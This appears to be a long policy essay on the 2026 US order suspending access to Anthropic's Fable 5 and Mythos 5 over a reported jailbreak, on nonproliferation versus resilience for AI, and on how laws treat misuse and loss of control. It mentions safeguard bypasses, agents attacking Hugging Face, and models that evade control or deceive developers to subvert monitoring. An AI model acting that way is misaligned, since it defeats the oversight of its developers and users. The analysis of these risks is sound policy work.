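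David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" operable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

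Anthropic replied on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the finding was narrow and the flaws minor and already known. After testing other models on the same material, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its older Opus 4.8 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

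If so, leaving Fable 5 available added little risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it says the government's researchers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new protections were "extraordinarily strong". Officials could still reasonably worry that a small gap in the protections would lead to a larger one. AISI's tests of an earlier Mythos model had shown that the abilities the protections blocked were dangerous, even if the Amazon researchers had not reached them.

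One export lawyer, in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive because, if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That reasoning supports a pause of a few days better than one of two and a half weeks. It also depends on someone settling the argument in public, which officials never did.

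### Why lawyers called it new

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

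He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power. The military intelligence rule seems a poor basis for a worldwide ban, since it is tied to a list of countries and the order applied equally to Canadians.

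The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule applies to a foreigner typing a question to Fable 5 only if the model is controlled technology and answering the question releases that technology to the user.

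Both steps are doubtful. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick named no such item. As for release, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. It adds that, as BIS explained in 2016, potential access is not a release if it reveals nothing. The bureau's advice on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014 supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked it.

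Commerce could respond that a model's answers can reveal the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard article considers this argument weak, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover finished software.

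Rozenshtein describes a better theory for the government. An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool may itself be controlled information, and the company plainly releases its model's answers. This theory fits the danger officials had in mind, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, which Fable 5's filters were already meant to block. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if the filters did not work, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein still thought the legal authority for the order "facially plausible", and certainly stronger than the authority for the Pentagon's decision earlier that year to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

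### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew it for both models. Anthropic restored public access the next day.

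In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on release procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane, a law firm that had opposed the order in court, notes that the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments remain secret.

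Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, and began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The criteria would be how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the government and the company had no agreed way to compare a minor bypass with a dangerous one. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests were right.

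The agreement gave officials much of what the voluntary scheme of 2 June had asked for. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in a commentary that the letter amounted to the compulsory approval system that Trump's order had disclaimed. That fairly describes the letter's effect, but the letter does not legally conflict with the order, because the disclaimer covers only its own section and does not limit the Commerce Department's other powers.

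No court decided whether those powers extended this far. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The same powers therefore remain available, and Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

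### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. It limited the release voluntarily, at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the group at about 20 organisations. The Next Web (2026) called this the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list.

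OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who need them, and said it planned to make the model generally available within weeks. It also said that Sol had not reached its Critical level for cyber capability. The government's concern evidently went beyond that threshold, and the agencies had not yet designed the scheme they were supposed to judge by.

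Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote critics who saw an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. One of them, Dean Ball, had advised the Trump administration on AI. OpenAI could call its arrangement voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the government had shown it could restrict a competitor's models.

### Whom the order reached

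The letter cut off access to both models within hours, without any inspections. The servers on which the models ran were a physical chokepoint. R Street argues that export controls need one and that cloud services lack it, because users register with little more than an email address and can disguise their location. But Anthropic's customers lost the models as soon as the company turned them off, whereas a country that has already received uranium can keep it after its supplier stops selling. The company had no way to separate one user from another, so an order aimed at foreign intelligence services also cut off any American hospitals and banks that used either model.

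The bypass concerned Fable 5, but the order covered both models, and the Glasswing partners were among those who lost access. The order was meant to keep a capability from hostile states, but for a while it also kept it from allies. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they would have needed to repair. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. American organisations regained access first, and on 30 June the company was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners abroad.

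An attacker could still use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which by Anthropic's account could do everything in the Amazon report. BIS could have sent OpenAI a similar letter, although officials reportedly had no plans to. It had no comparable power over Kimi, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, usually publishes its models' weights. Two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether only Anthropic's models had the worrying ability and whether his department had tested all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

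The uneven treatment made some people suspect a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. But the government lifted the order in under three weeks, and its request to OpenAI suggests it worried about strong hacking models in general. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. Amodei had called for such a power days earlier, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that the Commerce Department had used the power without a clear legal process.

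R Street expects other governments to conclude that they should build their own AI or find other suppliers. Nuclear history gives that prediction some support. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts to enrich uranium for foreign power stations. The resulting doubts about American supply helped persuade customers to turn to new European enrichment companies, which left the United States with less control over the material.

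## Where the nonproliferation model does not fit AI

The June 2026 order stopped access to two Anthropic models within hours, but it had no effect on the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Critics of the nonproliferation model expect that dangerous AI will increasingly be available, like Kimi, from someone beyond the reach of whoever wants to restrict it.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University, made the best-known argument that the nonproliferation model does not fit AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They name three differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI has uses in every field, none of its inputs is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and its strategic value grows gradually. Defenders of nonproliferation have a partial answer to each.

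### A technology with uses everywhere

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is still the most important political use of nuclear fission. AI, by contrast, is mostly a commercial technology, so controls on it mainly affect people who have no interest in weapons. Horowitz and Kahn add that a helpful AI model is only one of several things that could bring a country closer to weapons of mass destruction. Another is having more people with physics doctorates, and governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

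The comparison with doctorates is weaker than it seems, because a physicist takes years to train and may refuse to help, while thousands of people can use copies of one model at the same time. Governments also already restrict some knowledge. The United States, for example, requires licences for sharing nuclear technology. Exporting countries license germs and industrial chemicals even though these have ordinary uses. AI's wide usefulness makes controls more burdensome, which is a good reason to keep them narrow, but it doesn't rule them out.

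Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that AI has no line between civilian and weapons uses like the one in nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. But an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. One drug-design program, for example, produced 40,000 toxic candidates overnight.

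The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurrier than this suggests. The machines that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, which is why governments have argued for so long about Iran's enrichment program. A company that runs its own AI model can also allow some uses and block others, but only while it controls access. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply train the protections out of a model they have downloaded, so the objection holds almost completely for open-weight models.

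### Chips in place of uranium

Chips are AI's closest counterpart to uranium because so few companies can make them, but Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is temporary. Smugglers already get advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own, and manufacturers slightly behind the leaders are catching up fast. Developers also need fewer chips as their methods improve.

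Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear analogy, but they accept that training and running an advanced model takes a finite physical input, and they write that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply in 2024. Barnett (2026) is more confident still, noting in *The Closing Window* that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Controls on nuclear material also leaked, through A. Q. Khan's network among others, but few people conclude they were worthless.

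Nonproliferation controls are hard to apply to a trained AI model because, unlike uranium, it can be copied. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, because training leaves copies on many machines.

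### Value by degrees

Even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so it matters most whether a state has the bomb at all. AI is more like aircraft or engines, which give an advantage in proportion to how good they are. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a future superintelligence might give its maker a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

The argument that AI models matter less once newer ones appear is strong for rivalry between states but weaker for terrorism. A terrorist group does not need the best model, only one good enough for its purpose. If a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it would be as useful for that in ten years as on the day of its release. A hacking model would lose more of its usefulness with age, because defenders repair the flaws it can find.

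### Limiting the frontier and limiting a capability

Toner makes the strongest objection to nonproliferation as a defence against terrorists. She distinguishes two things a government might want to restrict. A frontier target is the most capable models at any given time, which always need enormous amounts of computing. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, no matter who has the model or how old it is. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, while a fixed capability is expensive when a company first develops it and then quickly gets cheaper.

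She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The system would become more intrusive and less effective every year. AI has developed this way, although nuclear technology has not.

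How fast training costs fall matters a great deal, and estimates vary. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes $100 million of computing today.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | $56 million | $31 million | $17 million |
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 |

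The rate of 3 is the older and more widely used figure. It comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, or a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3. It also cites a separate estimate that better methods cut the price of using open-weight models by a factor of 3.2 a year at a fixed score on a science test, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

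The rate of 6 times a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Meta had trained several sizes of its Llama models in the same way, so the researchers could estimate how much extra computing improves ability and credit the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their range runs from 1 to 50 times a year. After three years, the $100 million model would still cost $100 million at the low end and would cost $800 at the high end, so the range is too wide to use for planning. Most of the spread comes from one family, Llama 3.1, which implies a 20-fold fall each year, while the two older families imply 4-fold and 5-fold falls. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. Without it, their estimate is between the two usual rates.

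These figures measure computing, and the table converts them to dollars by assuming that the price of computing stays the same. But chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain at about 1.3 times a year, which would lower the table's $3.7 million to about $1.7 million. It also gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024.

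According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better methods have helped large training runs far more than small ones, which is a good reason not to extend the trend down to a laptop. The usual estimate is a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at a very small scale the gain could be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips over the same period. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often do, within only a couple of years, what once took a world-class cluster. That may be true of running a model somebody else has trained, but it is much less likely to be true of training one.

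### How far open-weight models lag

A terrorist group does not have to train its own model if a company publishes the weights of a good enough one. The more relevant measure is therefore how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The four-month figure treats an open model as caught up if it is not clearly worse than the closed one. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

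The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to public ones, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.

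Hacking is the only dangerous ability for which a government institute has measured the lag. AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short, self-contained problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran only a few simulations. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but did it when the testers asked again.

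A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test. It still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning software flaws into working attacks, The Decoder reported. So the lag may have grown again after the jump in ability with Mythos, as AISI had thought it might.

Writing for the Arms Control Association in April 2025, Pan and Cheng concluded that nuclear-style verification was "no longer sufficient" after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that was cheap to train and that users could run on their own machines. They add that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models that terrorists might use, and could not update its guidance fast enough if it had one. They propose taxing developers instead. The tax would still work partly by restricting access, because a company could reduce its tax by keeping its most dangerous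 models private. It would also depend on China's willingness to tax companies such as DeepSeek.

### What this does to the adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when a frontier model shows a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Based on the measured lags, the buffer for hacking is between four months and a year, plus however long the developer waits to release its model.

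A few months is enough to repair many software flaws but far too short for new regulation. The latest DNA screening rules, for example, will take full effect almost two and a half years after President Trump ordered them. Work on defences that slow has to start before the dangerous ability exists. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, which would lengthen the buffer by letting that work start earlier.

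She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known germs, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to that point. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI for beginners, so she may have dated the start too early. That is a less harmful mistake than dating it too late, since faster vaccines and better disease monitoring would also help against natural epidemics.

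### Liberty and competition

If the same AI capability keeps getting cheaper, a government that wants to contain it has to keep widening its controls. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this would lead to limits on open-weight models, then to licences for each new model, and perhaps to restrictions on where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop. In their view, such measures need an especially strong justification because they restrict people before any harm has occurred, fall on companies instead of attackers, and often rely on emergency powers or executive orders that bypass the normal democratic process.

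The best precedent for critics of the nonproliferation model is encryption. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

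*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by the same writers, argued that restricting powerful models to a few approved companies would also weaken competition, and that a society dependent on a few suppliers is more exposed when one of them fails. The June order gives this some support, since hospitals and banks that had built on one company's models would have lost access to them overnight.

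The objection that nonproliferation burdens innocent companies is less convincing, because other safeguards do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend better screening of DNA orders, which makes suppliers check every customer even though almost none are terrorists. Shops that sell explosives or poisons accept similar duties. The important difference is scale, because licensing general-purpose AI affects far more speech, research and business than checking orders for one kind of laboratory supply.

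### What nonproliferation can still do

All of the critics see some value in delay. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls provide time, and that the question is how to use it. Toner supports the current practice, in which companies keep new models private and open equivalents follow later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government testing before release could give defenders more time, if officials do it well.

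The falling cost gives a rough way to calculate how much time a control buys against someone who has to train a model themselves:

Years of delay = log(increase in the rival's cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If chip controls make training ten times more expensive, they delay it by about 2.1 years when costs fall threefold each year, and by about 1.3 years when costs fall sixfold. If they make it three times more expensive, the delays are one year and about seven months, respectively. These delays are useful, and comparable to or longer than the lag of open-weight models, but they are temporary, and chip controls do not stop anyone from downloading a finished model.

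Nuclear-style tools are better suited to limiting frontier AI development than small-scale use. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing how many companies or countries can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Such limits would also help against misuse. Open-weight models cannot copy an ability that no frontier model has reached, so a government that slowed the frontier would delay every dangerous capability still to come.

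Barnett, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a full version would require. States would ban training runs above a computing threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other states verify compliance. People could go on using existing models. He finds that this is still possible but getting harder as chips spread and developers learn to train models across many small sites. For the limits to work for more than a few months, governments would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient training, which Narayanan and Kapoor would find alarming. The plan assumes that no existing model is dangerous enough to need controls on its use, so anyone who doubts this will think the plan comes partly too late.

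*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether inspectors could verify such limits. It looks at how inspectors checked three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire weapons, American and Russian limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, and caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker early systems did fail. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked the sites that the government declared and missed the secret ones, and governments strengthened the system after this failure came to light. Some violations may have gone undiscovered, but the record is still better than many people assume.

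Baker then compares the main obstacles to verifying rules on AI with ones that negotiators have overcome before. Companies would worry about exposing their secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. On his rough estimate, inspections would cost no more than nuclear inspections do. Governments would have no legal precedent, but every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a limited one. He concludes that the difficulties could become no greater than those governments have managed before, provided that engineers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them and governments set up a modest first system early.

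Baker's conclusion covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, and it will apply to fewer dangerous models as the number of chips needed to train a given model falls. By Ansari's timetable, inspectors could not rely on chips that report their own use until 2032 at the earliest. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train at the end of 2026 would take about 140 six years later. Inspectors could then monitor the training of the most advanced models of 2032, but could not stop someone from training a model as capable as the best of 2026.

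Hatz defends the nuclear comparison differently, arguing that it can be useful even where it fails. If a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, finding out why is still instructive. This is a fair defence of scholars' use of the comparison, but governments may copy the policy without learning why it would not work.

### Resilience on the same terms

The critics' main alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand an attack whoever carries it out. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, suggests helping power and water companies prepare for AI-assisted hacking, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery. She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools,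 hospitals and small businesses, and would pay experts to look for flaws beyond technology companies' products.

Unlike nonproliferation, resilience does not depend on chips staying scarce, so a cheaper way to train models would not make it collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that one such breakthrough could undo a strategy that relies on a single chokepoint. Cheaper models would still mean more attackers to defend against.

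They are also encouraged by the record of programs that find software flaws far faster than any person. These programs have been freely available for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. But they mostly found possible flaws, which a skilled person then had to exploit. Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a test network by itself, so that record is a less reliable guide.

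Resilience has a poor record where it depends on governments. It needs money, new laws and cooperation among thousands of organisations, and an attacker can look for one that did nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this work, and think that is partly why it favours restrictions, which the president can impose alone. The admission weakens their case. Critics of nonproliferation often compare a realistic version of it with an ideal version of resilience.

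Resilience also would not prevent the first attack, which could kill a great many people before vaccines arrived if it used a contagious virus. Toner says she doesn't like our chances if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse.

The balance between restriction and resilience should probably depend on the danger. A model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them, so a short delay followed by wide access for defenders makes sense. Detailed help with making a virus is much less useful to defenders, so there is more reason to restrict it for longer, even if some people get around the restriction.

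## How laws, company thresholds and government institutes rank misuse and loss of control

A government has to define the danger before it can restrict dangerous models or prepare for attacks that use them. Most definitions written since 2023 mention loss of control, but fewer attach concrete tests or duties to it, and the most recent US federal definition omits it.

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Place of loss of control |
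|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | CBRN weapons, hacking | Evading human control by deception | Equal in the definition, lower in the work ordered |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Unintended problems of control | Equal, but no duties follow |
| US national security memorandum, October 2024 | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Tests for "system autonomy" | One of four test subjects, and the vaguest |
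| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | CBRN weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure | No item of its own | Subordinate |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Equal |
| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | CBRN weapons; hacking only if the model acts unsupervised | Evading the control of developer or user | Equal |
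| US executive order, June 2026 | Hacking | None | Absent |

### The autumn of 2023 and the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such a risk: a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

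CNAS (2023) reviewed the definition that November and described all three as potential national security risks, so at least one defence think tank already treated evasion of control as part of its field. But the definition's wording on evasion is loose enough to cover both a model that deceives its operators and a criminal who uses a model to hide from the authorities.

The order's instructions to departments were less balanced than its definition. One part covered AI and CBRN threats and another covered critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, each with tasks and deadlines, but no part was devoted to loss of control. The main practical provision about a model acting alone required companies to report any tests of whether their largest models could copy themselves.

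The order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump rescinded it on the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, and three days later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register (2025)). His order of June 2026 introduced the next federal definition of a dangerous model, which is based only on the model's hacking ability.

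Two days after Biden's order, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration at Rishi Sunak's summit. Before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks it would address. The declaration mentioned intentional misuse and unintended problems of control in the same sentence, then said that the signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It created no duties, but a recital, or explanatory clause, of the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the phrase about misuse and control almost word for word. The drafters of the EU's code of practice cited that recital as a basis for their list of risks.

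In October 2024 the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national security memorandum, fulfilled an instruction in Biden's order. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The institute was to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", while the Energy Department handled nuclear risks. Autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without people, matters for loss of control and also for misuse, because a terrorist could delegate work to the model. A companion document addressed arms-control specialists' older worry about military command by forbidding agencies to use AI to take people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

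### SB 1047, which named weapons and required an off switch

California's SB 1047 would have made developers legally responsible for preventing "critical harm". According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a page in a database of AI laws, that meant:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
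- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person had done it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The list does not include evading control. The bill's findings, which explain why legislators think a law is needed, mention the "creation and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction" and cyber weapons. But the California State Assembly committee staff who recommended the bill also called it a strong framework against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". Their analysis of the June 2024 version quoted a warning from AI company employees that such a loss of control might end in human extinction.

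That difference fits Helen Toner's suspicion that advocates present misuse in public because it sounds more respectable. A more innocent explanation is that drafters need harms a court can recognise, such as those caused by chemical weapons.

SB 1047's duties dealt with loss of control more directly than its definition of critical harm did. Before training began, a developer had to be able to shut down the training, the model and every copy the developer controlled. The first kind of incident a developer had to report was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. None of the later laws in California and New York requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

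Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Neither misuse nor loss of control was the reason for his veto. He turned to a group of experts, and the narrower bill that followed was mostly about disclosure, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

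### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires the model to have done one of three things:

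1. given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
3. evaded the control of its developer or user.

The findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together. By this measure the two dangers are equal.

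The second item seems, oddly, to exclude an attack in which a criminal gang uses a model to black out a city and supervises it closely, because people were in charge. SB 1047's wording on precise instructions would have covered that case. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that is meaningful oversight. Read literally, the law covers an attacker who supervises the model only when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. No court has yet interpreted the clause.

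SB 53's reporting rules are also stricter about models than about their users. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a loss of control injures or kills even one person. They must also report a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. They don't have to report a terrorist plot that a model helped to plan if the police stopped it, or the theft of model weights unless it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would probably have to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself.

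Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also assess the danger from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. Concern about terrorism alone would give the state little reason to require them, since terrorists don't normally have access to unreleased models.

For misuse, SB 53 tests for uplift by not counting information towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The comparison is therefore with the internet and books. A company can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers, though it could under the marginal-risk definition that Bengio and colleagues use.

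New York eventually adopted the same definition, but its RAISE Act began with a different term, "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. In an early version published by the New York State Senate, the harm had to come from either a CBRN weapon or a model committing a serious crime with limited human intervention. Loss of control appeared later in the text, among the things a developer's safety tests had to examine. Under the early version, a developer was not responsible for harm by an "intervening human actor" unless its activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. To decide that, courts would have had to consider the kind of evidence that the laboratory trials produce, and both sides could have cited the estimated 1.4-fold gain, because its range includes no gain.

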